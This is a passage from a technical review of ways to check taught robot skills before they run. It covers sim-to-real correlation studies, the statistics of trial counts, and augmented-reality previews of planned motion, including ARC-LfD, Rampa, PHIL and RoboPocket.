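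X Square Robot ran a single policy on eight tasks and correlated its simulated and real results, so each point in the comparison was a task instead of a policy. The correlation in success rate was 0.96 over five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket or pressing buttons in order, and 0.74 over all eight. The report's headline figure of 0.84 is the correlation for a progress score, which gives credit for each completed stage of a task. This comparison is more useful to an operator than one across policies, because it shows whether the simulator can predict which jobs a given policy will do well. However, five or eight points are very few for estimating a correlation, and the result depended heavily on which tasks were included.

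Learned world models can also rank policies. Wang and colleagues ran policies in their image-predicting network and on the real robot, across several tasks and training checkpoints, and report a strong correlation between the two sets of results.

### Testing the simulators against each other

These groups all tested their own simulators. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing ones, VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM, using the same five vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are neural policies that take a written instruction as well as camera images. The comparison covers up to nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real rankings of the policies under each of four kinds of change to the test conditions.

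| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the scene | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Positions of objects | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | not tested | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real robot tests when the wording changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the lighting or image quality changed. A simulator that predicts one kind of weakness very well can therefore be useless for predicting another. REALM was the most consistent, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.79 and an average MMRV of 0.03.

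The differences in the table are less certain than they look. With only five policies, a random ordering has about a 12% chance of reaching a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or better. The real robot made five attempts for each combination of policy, task and type of change. If each real success rate is an average over all nine tasks, it comes from 45 attempts, and its standard error is about 7 points for a policy that succeeds half the time. Policies whose success rates differ by less than that may be in the wrong order even in the real-robot ranking. According to the study, its results should not be read as a definitive ranking of the simulators.

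The researchers then tried to improve REALM's predictions by fine-tuning the policies (training them a little more) on demonstrations recorded in the simulator. They wanted to adapt the policies to simulated images and physics so that they would behave in the simulator more as they do in reality. The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875, and the MMRV halved to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the policies' sensitivity to different kinds of change matched reality less well than without any fine-tuning, probably because the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks.

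This method is reasonable for comparing policies but awkward as a check before a first run. Fine-tuning changes the policy, so the simulated result applies to the adapted version. Some policies became worse at stacking a cube after the extra training. If the robot will run the original version, the operator has to assume that both versions would fail in the same ways.

### Tasks that break the match

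Simulation predicts real results least well on tasks that need precision. The three tasks that lowered X Square Robot's correlation were putting glasses on a shelf, sliding a ring onto a rod and stacking three cups. In all three, the policy could not make up for the simulator's flaws by trying again, although it had done so with the spoon.

In this case the simulator underestimated how well the real robot would do, but contact errors can also make it overestimate. To investigate this, Zhang and colleagues recorded the commands that policies had sent to the real robot and replayed them in simulation from the same starting arrangements. The replayed commands don't depend on how a policy reacts to simulated images, so disagreements between the simulated and real outcomes come mainly from the physics and from small errors in the starting positions. The next table counts these disagreements across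 the runs of all the checkpoints.

| Task | Replayed runs | Succeeded in simulation | Of those, failed in reality | Failed in simulation | Of those, succeeded in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing the toy | 300 | 143 | 37 (26%) | 157 | 25 (16%) |
| Threading the rope | 405 | 304 | 28 (9%) | 101 | 24 (24%) |
| Pushing the block | 192 | 64 | 1 (2%) | 128 | 17 (13%) |

For the toy, about one in four simulated successes was a false pass, where the real robot had failed. Zhang and colleagues think simplified contact or friction is the likely cause. For the block, most errors were false alarms, where the real robot had succeeded but the simulation failed, possibly because the friction or starting position was slightly off.

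Toy packing is also the task for which Zhang and colleagues found their highest correlation, 0.94. Success rates can match well even when many individual predictions are wrong, because false passes and false alarms partly cancel out over many runs. Across the toy replays, the simulated success rate was 48% and the real one 44%, although 62 of the 300 outcomes disagreed.

### Why ranking policies is easier than vouching for one

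A developer using simulation to decide which of five policies to try first on a single robot only needs to know how the policies compare, so errors that affect all five equally do no harm. If the simulated gripper is too slippery, every policy drops more cups, but the best one may still rank first. An operator with one taught skill has nothing to compare it with, so the same error can make a sound skill look faulty. If the simulated gripper holds too well, the operator can miss a real fault.

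*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tested policies on a simulated task of putting a banana in a box, then replaced the banana with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber in turn, fine-tuning briefly for each. The success rates changed from object to object, but the order of the policies stayed the same. The paper takes this as evidence that small mismatches between simulated and real objects matter less than the overall fidelity of the simulator. That is a fair conclusion about ranking, although it comes from one task in one simulator. An operator who wants to know how often the robot will fail needs the success rate, which did change with the object.

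The published correlations also come mostly from neural policies, and they mainly concern whether a policy completes its task. They are not evidence for or against the simpler collision checks an engineer can run on a keyframe skill.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an operator accepts that a ranking is not enough and decides to run the skill until its record is convincing. If the skill fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the operator needs enough clean runs that this chance is no more than 5%:

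(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.05, this gives n ≥ 58.4, so the operator needs 59 clean runs, or 299 to rule out a failure rate of 1%. Dividing 3 by the failure rate approximates these numbers, giving 60 and 300. If one run fails, the operator needs 93 runs in total, with no other failures, to support the 5% limit.

A few successful runs are weak evidence that a skill is reliable. At 95% confidence, ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, and five with a rate as high as 45%.

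Physical runs may take a minute or two each, including the time to put the objects back, so 59 would take an hour or two. A simulator can complete 299 during a lunch break. But the simulated runs must sample the conditions in which the robot will work. If the simulator is deterministic and every run starts with the cup in the same place, all 299 runs will be identical and provide no more evidence than one.

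Even a well-designed set of simulated runs only limits the failure rate in the simulator. To say something about the real robot, the operator also needs to know how often the simulator passes a run that would fail in reality. Call that probability δ, and call the simulated failure rate p_sim. Every real failure corresponds either to a simulated failure or to a false pass, so

p_real ≤ p_sim + δ.

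Hundreds of simulated runs without a failure can bring the upper limit on p_sim below 1%, but they don't change δ. In Zhang and colleagues' toy-packing replays, 37 of 300 runs were false passes, which puts δ at about 12%. If a simulator used the friction of a dry cup, δ could be much larger when the real cups are wet.

Measuring δ directly requires running the real robot. By the calculation above, showing that δ is below 5% takes 59 real runs, each paired with a simulated one, without a single false pass. Testing the skill without a simulator would take just as many. An operator can avoid these runs by assuming that δ, once measured on earlier skills, will be about the same for the next one. That may be reasonable for another pick-and-place skill with the same cup and gripper, but much less so if the last skill moved wooden blocks and the new one packs a plush toy.

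### Correcting the simulator with a few real runs

If the operator can afford some real runs but not 59, it is possible to combine them with a large number of simulated ones. The statistical idea, known as prediction-powered inference, is to use the simulator for most of the estimate and the real runs to correct its bias. Let S̄ be the success rate over many simulated runs. For each of n real runs, let Yₖ be 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let Xₖ be the result of a simulated run from the same starting arrangement. The corrected estimate of the real success rate is

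S̄ + (1/n) Σₖ (Yₖ − Xₖ).

Suppose a skill succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated runs. The operator repeats 40 of the starting arrangements on the real robot, and the skill succeeds 30 times, compared with 35 times in simulation from the same arrangements. The real success rate on this sample is 12.5 percentage points lower (5/40), and subtracting that from 90% gives an estimate of 77.5% for the real robot. This estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased, provided that the 40 arrangements are a random sample of those the robot will encounter.

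How much work this saves depends on how often the two results agree run by run. With many simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is about Var(Y − X)/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for the real runs alone. Based on the replay counts from Zhang and colleagues, the operator would need roughly 17% fewer real runs to reach the same precision for packing the toy, 33% fewer for threading the rope and 64% fewer for pushing the block. These savings are probably overestimates, because the replays copied the real robot's commands. A policy reacting to simulated images would tend to drift from what it does on the real robot, so the results would agree less often. If they agree too rarely, the combined estimate has a higher variance than one from the real runs alone, and the operator does better without the simulator.

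The method also estimates an average, so it can miss rare failures. If a skill spills one cup in fifty, there is a 45% chance that 40 real runs will include no spill. The robot has to run before there is anything to correct, so the method can't be used as a check before the first run.

### Predicting failures under changed conditions

Nobody can test a skill on a real table with every kind of lighting, tablecloth and stray object. Red teaming means looking for conditions that make a system fail. Predictive red teaming is an attempt to estimate those failures without running the robot in those conditions.

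One way to predict how a change in the scene will affect a policy is to edit camera images from ordinary runs with an image-generating model, for example by darkening the room or adding a red mug beside the bowl. Software then measures how much the policy's internal response to the edited images differs from its response to ordinary ones. A large difference suggests that the change will hurt performance. With some real results for calibration, software can convert the size of the difference into a predicted success rate. Failure detectors that monitor a policy during execution can use a similar signal.

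The method needs no model of the workspace, so it takes much less work than a full simulation. Because it uses edited still images, it can reveal that a policy has trouble with a red mug, but it can't show what happens after the first wrong movement. It also can't find contact errors, since a wet cup and a dry one may look the same. An unusual internal response is only a warning, because the policy may still choose the right action.

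A closed-loop simulator can make the same kinds of change and simulate their effects. Kim and colleagues covered one camera at a time while π0.5, one of the stronger policies in their tests, tried to pick up objects. Its success rate fell to 2% without the wrist camera and to 20% without the external camera. Changing the brightness of the lights had little effect, but the policy did worse when the arm started in an unusual posture. Rewording the instruction also changed the gap between policies. An earlier policy, π0, was within a point of π0.5 when the wording was common in its training data, and 14 points behind otherwise.

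Whether such predictions hold on a real robot is a separate question from whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. To measure it, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* defines a policy's sensitivity to a type of change d as

I_d = (S_max − S_d) / (S_max − S_min),

where S_d is its success rate under that change, and S_max and S_min are its highest and lowest success rates across all the types of change. The least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most damage, with an average sensitivity of 1.0, followed by moved objects at 0.68, reworded instructions at 0.24 and altered appearance at 0.01. REALM produced the same order, although it exaggerated the effect of wording. VLA-Arena gave moved objects a sensitivity of 1.0 and unfamiliar objects only 0.30, so an engineer relying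 on it would have spent most of the effort on the wrong weakness.

Test results also depend on exactly what is changed. REALM's original test of moved objects moved only the things around the object the robot had to handle, so a policy that had memorised a single movement could pass. The researchers moved the target object too before running their comparison.

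## How is a taught skill shown in the real workspace before it runs?

An augmented-reality overlay adds only the robot's planned movement to the operator's view of the real table. The operator wears a headset, watches a virtual gripper or whole arm move among the real objects, and decides whether the robot may do the same.

### From planned motion to a picture on the table

A headset tracks its own position in the room, but not the robot's. Registration works out where the robot is relative to the headset, usually through an object that the headset can find and whose position relative to the robot is fixed. *Interactive Robot Knowledge Patching using Augmented Reality* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) displayed a coded tag on the robot's screen for a HoloLens, Microsoft's headset, to find. In *ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for planning robot motions, the user lays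 a marker on a table or floor, and the software places the virtual robot's base there. *Rampa* (Dogangun, Bahar and colleagues, 2024) used a 3D-printed holder that stands on the robot's base and takes one of the headset's hand controllers.

The software can then convert every point of the planned motion from the robot's coordinates to the headset's:

p_H = T_HM T_MB p_B,

where p_B is the point measured from the robot's base, T_MB converts from the base to the marker, and T_HM converts from the marker to the headset. If everything lies on one line, with the marker 1.2 m in front of the headset, the base 0.3 m beyond the marker and a waypoint 0.5 m beyond the base, the headset draws the waypoint 2 m away. An error in either conversion shifts the whole drawing. When Dogangun and colleagues repeated their calibration ten times, the real gripper ended up 2 cm from its target on average.

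After registration, the headset's own tracking holds the drawing in place, so the operator can walk around it and view it from behind. In the HoloLens system, the labels on the robot's joints stayed in place even when the tag was out of view.

The software also needs a motion to draw. A keyframe skill provides a series of waypoints, and a trajectory model provides a curve. A neural policy provides only its next action chunk. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, a 2026 paper on human intervention, draws this chunk as two coloured lines, one for each gripper tip.

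Drawing the motion can itself introduce errors. A planner typically outputs sets of joint angles with a time for each, and *ROS2MR* (Berrezueta-Guzman, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) presents a converter that turns them into frames for a headset, played at 30 frames a second. If a planner stored a ten-second carry as 50 points and each point became one frame, the whole motion would play in under two seconds, so the converter calculates the positions in between. The error in these positions was negligible when the planner also supplied joint velocities. Without velocities, the converter joined the points with straight lines, and widely spaced points gave a root-mean-square error of 0.85 degrees. An error of that size at the base joint of an arm stretched out 85 cm would move the drawn gripper by about 13 mm, more than the 10 mm of clearance in the earlier crate example.

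Most systems then work in much the same way. *Immersive Robot Programming Interface for Human-Guided Automation and Randomized Path Planning* (2024) describes a loop in which the computer simulates the arm's movement along the path, the headset shows it, and the operator moves any waypoint that leads to a collision or another problem. The loop repeats until the operator confirms that every link of the arm follows a safe path, and the software sends the motion to the robot only after that confirmation. In ERUPT, the operator watches the drawn arm and then presses an "Execute Trajectory" button.

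### What the real workspace replaces

The main claim for overlays is that people can check a skill in the real workspace instead of building a model of it. Luebbers and colleagues present their 2021 system, ARC-LfD, as a way to check a skill without modelling the entire environment. Diehl and colleagues also list saving modelling work as one advantage of their tool, which places a simulated robot in the real scene and displays a description of each action as the robot performs it.

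The claim holds for a person who is looking, but software that plans a path around a box still needs data about the box. In ERUPT, the user can draw simple shapes around real obstacles with the hand controllers, or load the boxes that the headset creates around furniture when it scans the room. ERUPT then passes these shapes to the planner. Rampa displays a warning when the drawn arm collides with a scanned surface, but its scan covers only static surroundings. Both systems therefore use a partial model, though it takes much less work to build than the models a physics simulator needs. If the user forgets to add a box in ERUPT, the planner may plan a path through it, but the user may still see the drawn arm enter the real box.

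Real objects also don't react to a drawn robot. When the drawn gripper closes on the cup and moves away, the real cup stays on the table. An operator can judge where the arm will go, but has to imagine the cup moving with it and what will happen to the contents.

### How ARC-LfD learns with constraints

ARC-LfD combines a headset display with an earlier algorithm, Concept Constrained Learning from Demonstration. In *Abstract Constraints for Safe and Robust Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Mueller describes the constraints as true-or-false conditions that apply over parts of the robot's motion.

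The algorithm first lines up the demonstrations with a method called dynamic time warping. Let d(xᵢ, yⱼ) be the distance between pose i of one recording and pose j of another. The lowest total cost of matching the two recordings up to those poses is

D(i, j) = d(xᵢ, yⱼ) + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)].

The three options in the brackets let the method advance along either recording or both. If the teacher paused halfway across the table in one demonstration, many poses from that pause match a single pose in the other, and the rest of the movement stays aligned.

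After grouping the aligned points into keyframes, the algorithm attaches the teacher's constraints to them. It marks a boundary keyframe wherever the set of constraints changes, such as where the cup reaches the bowl and may start to tip. It then deletes keyframes that differ very little from their neighbours, which keeps the skill compact and prevents the arm from backtracking. It never deletes a boundary keyframe, since that would make it less clear where the constraints change.

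Next, the algorithm draws sample points from each keyframe's distribution, discards those that break a constraint, and fits a new distribution to the rest. How well this works depends on the demonstrations. In an invented example, the gripper's height at one keyframe is normally distributed with a mean of 12 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm. If the operator requires a height above 15 cm, about 16% of samples comply, and the algorithm needs about 630 draws to collect 100 usable points. If the operator requires a height above 21 cm, only about one sample in 740 complies, and the algorithm needs about 74,000 draws. If the teacher had varied the height more, with a standard deviation of 6 cm, about 1,500 draws would be enough for the 21 cm requirement.

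### What the operator sees and edits

In the original algorithm, constraints had to be in place during the demonstration. Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues explained in *Augmented Reality Interface for Constrained Learning from Demonstration* (2019) that this was difficult because the teacher could not see the constraints while guiding the arm or check the result in the robot's own surroundings. Their augmented reality interface, ARC-LfD, lets the operator add or change constraints after the demonstration.

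The operator wears a HoloLens and sees one virtual gripper for each keyframe, in a pose sampled at random from those the constraints allow. The grippers' colours run from green to grey in keyframe order, except that any gripper that breaks a constraint is bright red. When the operator selects a gripper by pinching the air, a translucent purple shape appears for each constraint that applies to it.

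| Constraint | What the headset draws | What the operator sets |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A plane with arrows | A height, and whether the gripper must stay above or below it |
| Orientation | A cone and a fan on the gripper | The required rotation and the permitted deviation |
| Over-under | A cylinder | A target position and the radius within which the gripper must stay above it |

To edit a constraint, the operator adjusts its shape against the real scene, for example by placing the cylinder over the bowl. The operator then assigns it to one or more keyframes and sends the change to the learning program. The program rebuilds the keyframes with the same sampling method and returns a new set of drawn grippers. The operator can repeat this cycle until satisfied, and then the robot runs the skill.

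Luebbers and colleagues tried the system on the crate, foam-block and pouring tasks described earlier. For the crate, the user set the object's final orientation, first for a horizontal crate and then for a vertical one. The robot completed all three changed tasks without new demonstrations. The process took 120 seconds per skill on average, which included viewing the skill, making and applying the constraint, relearning, viewing the result and approving it.

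The user in all three tasks was a member of the research team. The case studies therefore show that the system works for someone who understands keyframes and knows what the experiment is about, but not that a newcomer would notice a problem or choose the right constraint to fix it. The 2019 paper outlined an experiment to compare constraints shown in a headset, on a screen or not at all, but did not report results.

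ARC-LfD displays only the waypoints, not the motion between them. Mueller, Tabrez and Hayes note this limit in *Interactive Constrained Learning from Demonstration Using Visual Robot Behavior Counterfactuals* (2021) and propose animating that motion. In the foam-block task, a height constraint replaced the obstacle model that a planner would normally use. An operator who saw only raised waypoints had to assume that the arm would stay high between them. As with a replay on a screen, the operator approves only the sample of waypoints that the headset displays.

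Mueller and colleagues also note that ARC-LfD can't display two versions of a skill together. To see what would happen without the height constraint, an operator has to remove it, relearn the skill and remember how the old version looked. Mueller and colleagues suggest drawing the versions side by side and adding success indicators, such as a green outline around the bowl if a simulation shows the contents landing in it. Such an indicator would be useful, but somebody would have to model the cup, its contents and the bowl, work that the overlay otherwise avoids. The paper describes a user study of these additions but reports no results. *MOMO* (2026) has controls for viewing an original skill and its edited version, but it draws them in a 3D model of the robot's cell on a screen.

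### A virtual robot that acts out the plan

Drawing the objects too is one way to show what will happen to them. *Explainable Human-Robot Training and Cooperation with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this, built at the Honda Research Institute for a two-armed robot that does kitchen tasks. The robot learns each skill as a set of symbols that record when the skill applies, what actions it involves and what it changes. A planning program combines the skills to carry out spoken requests. If asked for iced tea, the robot might heat water in a kettle or a microwave, then cool the tea in a fridge or with ice cubes.

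Before the real robot moves, a virtual copy of it appears over its body, along with virtual copies of the real objects. The virtual robot carries out the plan with these objects, and the operator then approves or corrects it. If the plan includes putting a metal jug in the microwave, the operator can see the virtual jug go in. A path drawn for the gripper alone would show the reach towards the microwave but not the jug.

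This kind of preview is well suited to catching intent errors at the level of the whole task, such as a wrong tool or a missing step. Wang and colleagues also have the robot question the teacher before planning anything. After a demonstration with milk in the microwave, the robot can ask whether water may go in too, while the headset highlights the water and the microwave.

However, the system needs more modelling than ARC-LfD. Each real object carries a marker that a fixed camera tracks, and somebody has to prepare a virtual copy of the object. The operator can still see an unmarked object, but it will be missing from the virtual performance. A virtual jug also follows its animation, so a successful performance is weak evidence that the real gripper can hold the real jug. The paper demonstrates the system but does not test whether people find errors using it.

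*SHRIMP* (2026) similarly lets the user inspect a plan in a physics simulation. After the first simulated run, the user can select a single step of a job such as cleaning a table and watch the robot perform it. This makes a long plan easier to examine, but the user judges it in a simulated copy of the scene rather than in the real workspace.

### Rampa: drawing, learning and previewing in one headset

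In ARC-LfD, teachers still demonstrate by moving the real arm. In Rampa, the teacher pinches thumb and finger together and draws the path in the air. A virtual copy of the robot, a large industrial arm, can follow the hand as it draws. The teacher can play the path back, pause it, rewind to where it went wrong and redraw the rest.

Several drawn paths can then train a probabilistic movement primitive, a trajectory model that represents each demonstration as a weighted sum of fixed curves and fits a normal distribution to the weights. The operator places a virtual cube where the arm should pass, and the software calculates the most likely path through it. If a and b are the gripper's heights at two moments, with means μ_a and μ_b, standard deviations σ_a and σ_b, and correlation ρ, fixing b changes the expected value of a to

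μ_a + ρ(σ_a/σ_b)(b − μ_b).

Suppose the demonstrations pass over an obstacle at an average height of 20 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the operator puts the cube at 30 cm. If the height at an earlier moment has a standard deviation of 4 cm and a correlation of 0.6 with the height over the obstacle, the path at that moment will rise by 0.6 × (4/5) × 10 = 4.8 cm. Lifting the arm over an obstacle can therefore bring it closer to a shelf that it passed safely before. The virtual robot runs through the whole new path, so the operator can look for such side effects before sending the path to the real arm.

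Dogangun and colleagues compared Rampa with kinesthetic teaching, in which a person moves the robot's arm by hand, in a study of 20 people, half of them new to robotics. Participants guided a ball through a basketball hoop, used a hanging chain to pick up an object by its hook, and taught the robot to avoid obstacles of different sizes. Rampa was faster for all three tasks. Newcomers took an average of 7.5 seconds with Rampa and 33.3 seconds with kinesthetic teaching for the ball, 19.2 and 92.1 seconds for the chain, and 40.9 and 60.7 seconds for the obstacles. Participants rated Rampa's usability at 83 out of 100, compared with 62 for kinesthetic teaching, and reported a lower workload with Rampa.

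Nineteen of the 20 participants said Rampa was safer. That is plausible, since nobody has to push an industrial arm around, but it is an opinion about the teaching method. Participants previewed their paths and tested their trained models on a new obstacle, but the experiment did not measure how many faulty skills they would have caught. The models were about equally accurate whichever teaching method people used, so the study is good evidence of faster teaching but little evidence of better checking.

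Other systems use an overlay to improve the demonstrations themselves. In *Augmented Reality and Proxy Grippers Improve Demonstration-based Robot Skill Learning* (2023), Mueller, Luebbers and colleagues give the teacher camera-tracked tongs, and the overlay draws a robot arm that follows them. The arm's colour is meant to warn the teacher when the gripper can't follow the tongs, and the teacher can replay each demonstration before accepting it. They had proposed a user study but not yet run it. *RUMI* (2026) also draws the robot while a person demonstrates with a hand-held gripper, so that the person can avoid motions the real arm could not reproduce.

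These checks come before learning and can keep a bad demonstration out of the data. But eight acceptable demonstrations can still produce a skill that tips the cup, so the operator also needs to see what the robot has learned.

### Showing the robot's knowledge instead of its path

Liu and colleagues used a headset to display the structure of a skill rather than its motion. They recorded 20 demonstrations of people opening medicine bottles and divided them into short actions such as "approach", "grasp", "twist" and "pull". A learning program arranged the actions in an And-Or graph. The robot carries out all the branches of an And-node in order, but chooses only one branch of an Or-node, according to learned probabilities. One possible sequence is approach, grasp, twist, ungrasp, move, grasp, twist, pull.

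The operator can see the graph beside the robot, follow each choice as the robot makes it, and see arrows showing the force on the gripper. A graph is more useful than a drawn path when a skill contains alternatives. If two Or-nodes each offer two equally likely branches, the robot has four possible sequences, and a single preview shows only one of them. The graph shows all four, but it doesn't show whether the robot's elbow will hit a shelf.

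The graph can also expose a fault that is almost invisible in a drawn path. Child-proof caps must be pushed down while they are twisted, but the hand tracker recorded positions, not forces, so the robot learned to twist without pushing. A drawn gripper would have moved to the right place and turned the right way, but someone who knows how the caps work could notice that the graph has no "push".

To repair the skill, the user dragged a virtual gripper downwards to define a push, then added the push to the graph. The robot's success rate rose from 30% to 90% on one child-proof bottle and from 20% to 70% on two others. On an ordinary bottle, it fell from 90% to 80%, which Liu and colleagues treat as no real difference.

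In their account, though, the user diagnosed the missing push by watching the robot fail and looking at the force readings, so the experiment shows a successful repair but doesn't test checking in advance. The method also needs a skill made up of named actions, and trajectory models and neural policies have no such list to display.

The 2018 paper includes no user study. A follow-up, *Patching interpretable And-Or-Graph knowledge representation using augmented reality* (2021), reports psychological experiments in which people trusted the robot more when given explanations based on the graph than when given other forms of explanation. But when an operator is checking a skill before its first run, more trust leaves them worse off if the skill is faulty.

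## Can the motion of a neural policy be previewed?

A headset can show where a neural policy is about to move the arm, but only for the next second or two. Unlike a keyframe skill, the policy has no planned motion for the pour while the cup is still on the table, because it will compute that motion from images the camera has not yet recorded.

### Why the preview is short

To draw motion beyond the current chunk, software would need the image the camera will record after the arm moves. That image depends on whether the fingers close on the cup or knock it over.

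A learned world model could supply predicted images, but its errors would build up from chunk to chunk. *FutureRTC* (2026) uses prediction more modestly, to keep the robot moving without delays. Its software predicts the encoded form of an upcoming camera image, so that the policy can compute its next chunk before the robot has finished the current one. Training pushes this early chunk towards the one the policy would have computed from the real image. An operator who used the same method to look further ahead would be judging a motion computed from an image the camera might never capture.

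The robot could also run every chunk to the end and so follow each drawing exactly. *NestDex* (2026) argues against this because the policy would react late to new images and the arm could jerk where one chunk meets the next. Its own policy computes a new chunk at every time step and averages the overlapping predictions for each moment. This makes the motion smoother, but the averaged action may not match any single chunk, so a drawing of the latest chunk would be slightly wrong from the start.

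Many policies also involve chance. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk in several steps, so the same image can lead to different chunks. One may take the arm to the left of a box and another to the right. If the preview and the robot used separately generated chunks, an operator could approve the left-hand path and then watch the arm go right. The software therefore has to send the robot the same chunk that it showed in the preview.

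### PHIL: a preview while the robot runs

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* presents a system called PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop) that previews a neural policy's motion, using a real arm and a Meta Quest 3 headset. Two lines trace the gripper tips and darken towards the later actions. The gap between the lines shows whether the gripper is open or closed, and their arrangement shows its orientation.

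Each chunk contains 30 actions, and the robot carries out 20 per second, so the drawing shows the next 1.5 seconds of motion. After 10 actions, or 0.5 seconds, the policy computes a new chunk from the latest images and the robot discards the old chunk's remaining 20 actions. The robot will therefore follow the first third of each drawing unless the operator steps in, but the rest is a forecast, and the next chunk may differ from it. A ten-second carry takes 20 chunks, and the operator never sees more than 15% of it at once.

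How much warning the operator gets depends on whether successive chunks agree. A mistake can be visible up to 1.5 seconds before it happens if they do, but the warning may be less than half a second if a new chunk suddenly turns towards an obstacle. For example, if an operator needs 0.7 seconds to notice a problem and react, a gripper moving at 20 cm per second travels 14 cm in that time. The operator can stop it before it reaches a box 25 cm along the drawn path, but not before it hits a box 8 cm away that a new chunk has turned it towards.

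To take over, the operator holds a trigger and steers the gripper with the hand controller. The policy still computes a new chunk every half-second, which the headset draws but the robot doesn't execute. When a drawn path looks right, the operator releases the trigger and the policy regains control immediately.

PHIL then uses these takeovers to train the policy. It treats every chunk drawn during a takeover as rejected, except the last one before the operator let go. It pairs each rejected chunk, A⁻, with the 30 actions that the robot actually carried out from the same moment, A⁺. A three-second takeover that starts just as a new chunk arrives covers six chunks and yields five pairs. Let ℓ(A) be the policy's ordinary imitation loss on a chunk A, which is lower the better the policy reproduces that chunk. Training minimises

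L = L_base + λ L_pref,

where L_base is the imitation loss on the original demonstrations, λ is a weight, and L_pref is the average over all pairs of

−log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)]).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β sets how sharply the formula separates the two chunks. L_pref falls as the policy comes to fit the correction better than the chunk it replaced. The method assumes the operator disliked everything drawn while the trigger was down. An operator who holds the trigger a second too long may label one or two good chunks as mistakes in the data.

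### What the preview contributed

The PHIL experiments covered four real tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot on a stove and closing the lid, and putting a lemon in a drawer. The main comparison was with HG-DAgger, in which the operator watches the robot without a preview and takes over when something goes wrong or seems about to. The policy learns to imitate these corrections. Both methods used five correction episodes per condition. A diffusion policy averaged about 30% success without corrections, 44.0% with HG-DAgger and 70.3% with PHIL. X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action policy, averaged about 32% without corrections, 57.8% with HG-DAgger and 76.9% with PHIL.

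PHIL differs from HG-DAgger in both the preview and the training, so these figures do not show which one helped. Further tests with the diffusion policy and the fewest demonstrations separate the effects of the two. The table gives success rates averaged over the four tasks, each based on 100 runs. The uncorrected policy averaged 16%.

| How the operator collected corrections | Imitation training (HG-DAgger) | Preference training (PHIL) |
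|---|---|---|
| Without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| With the preview | 40% | 54% |
| Two episodes with it, three without | 52% | 12% |

Under imitation training, success was only 3 percentage points higher with the preview. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so this is no evidence that the preview helped. Preference training on the same previewed corrections raised success from 40% to 54%, but without the preview it did no better than imitation. The gain seems to come from combining the preview with preference training. A likely reason is that an operator who takes over early can demonstrate the task without first undoing a mistake, which the policy might otherwise learn to do as well.

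The bottom row makes the result look fragile. Plain imitation of the mixed corrections came close to PHIL's best result, while preference training on the same mixture left the policy slightly worse than with no corrections. The paper reports this drop but doesn't explain it. Each condition also used one set of five correction episodes per task, and a different set might have given different results.

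The preview had a much clearer effect on how the robot moved. In 120 successful runs, policies trained by imitation on late corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away and retrying when nothing had gone wrong. Policies trained on previewed corrections made 21.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) tested a similar idea in simulation. Its one-second preview showed what would happen if the policy repeated its current action for ten steps, which may differ from what the policy would really do. In a driving simulator with a human supervisor, the method reached 76% success, compared with 46% for the best alternative. In a separate test, removing the preference training and keeping only imitation of the takeovers cut success from 81% to 42%. A neural network played the supervisor in that test and took over according to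 a fixed rule, so the result shows the value of the training but not how well people read a preview.

The PHIL paper refers to "the operator" throughout and does not report how many people took part or how many faults the operator saw or missed. The success rates measure the policy after training, when nobody was correcting it. They are good evidence that PHIL can improve a policy, but weak evidence that a person can use the preview to catch mistakes.

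Software could monitor the policy instead. *AutoIntervene* (2026) describes a monitor that scores the current images together with the actions the policy is about to take. It needs both because similar images can require different actions at different stages. For example, an opaque cup above a bowl looks the same before and after pouring, but the robot should tip it only if it hasn't poured yet.

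### RoboPocket: a preview without a robot

PHIL's preview appears while the arm is already moving, so the user is supervising a run in progress. *RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) previews a policy with no robot present. The user holds an iPhone attached to a 3D-printed gripper shaped closely like the real robot's. The phone sends its camera image to a server, the policy computes a chunk of actions, and the phone draws the predicted path over the scene as a row of virtual coins, all in under 150 milliseconds. The tilt of each coin shows how the gripper would turn.

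The user then moves the handheld gripper along the coins. At the end of the path, the phone takes a new image and the policy computes the next chunk. Moving the gripper by hand produces the images that a robot's movement would have produced, so the user can follow the policy through a whole task in short stretches. The policy plans 1.6 seconds ahead (16 actions at 10 per second), and a real robot would execute the first 8 actions. That is hardly longer than PHIL's lookahead, but the user can study the path for as long as necessary because nothing moves in the meantime.

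If the path looks wrong, the user demonstrates the right motion. A server trains the policy on equal parts of old demonstrations and new corrections, and within minutes the phone shows the updated policy's predictions. The user can also press a button to request a new prediction at any time. In a block-sorting test, this cut the average time per useful correction from 75.7 to 39.1 seconds without a noticeable change in the final score.

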